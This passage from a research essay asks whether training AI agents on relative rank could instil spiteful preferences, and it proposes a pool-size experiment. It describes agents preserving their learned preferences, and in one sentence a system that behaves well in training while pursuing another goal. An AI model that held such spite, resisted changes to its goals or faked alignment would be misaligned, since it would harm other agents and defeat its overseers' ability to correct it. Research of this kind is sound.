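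One theoretical reason to expect some carry-over is that a single preference that guides behaviour in many games may be easier to acquire than a separate rule for each, as DiGiovanni and colleagues argued about complexity costs. But a rule such as "lower the other's score when there is a ranking" is also simple, and would do no harm without a ranking.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so a spiteful preference could outlast the training that produced it. Whether developers can prevent this depends on how a system's goals form. If motives from early training shape its final goals, developers have to predict which motives will arise and how they will combine. If early motives leave no trace, the final goals depend on the final training objective and the kinds of solution neural networks find most easily. In that case, a less competitive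 objective could reduce spite, unless the system merely behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that reducing spite in this way is possible.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues asked whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They also asked whether any difference persists after further training or appears in unfamiliar tasks, and described such questions as "largely unanswered". Kanchi has since compared the two rewards as stated in instructions, but no experiment appears to have tested whether a preference learned in ranked training carries over to a new setting, and none has directly tested the effect of pool size.

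Such an experiment could train copies of one model in round-robins of three and of forty agents, where spending 1 point takes 5 from an opponent. Attacking improves an agent's standing among three but not among forty. Some copies would train on their rank in the whole pool, others on their rank in a split pool or on their own points. Each copy could then choose between options like those in *neuralFOMO*, facing a stranger, with no ranking or audience. If only the copies from the small ranked pool came to prefer option D, that would be the first direct evidence that selection against a few rivals can make an AI system spiteful.
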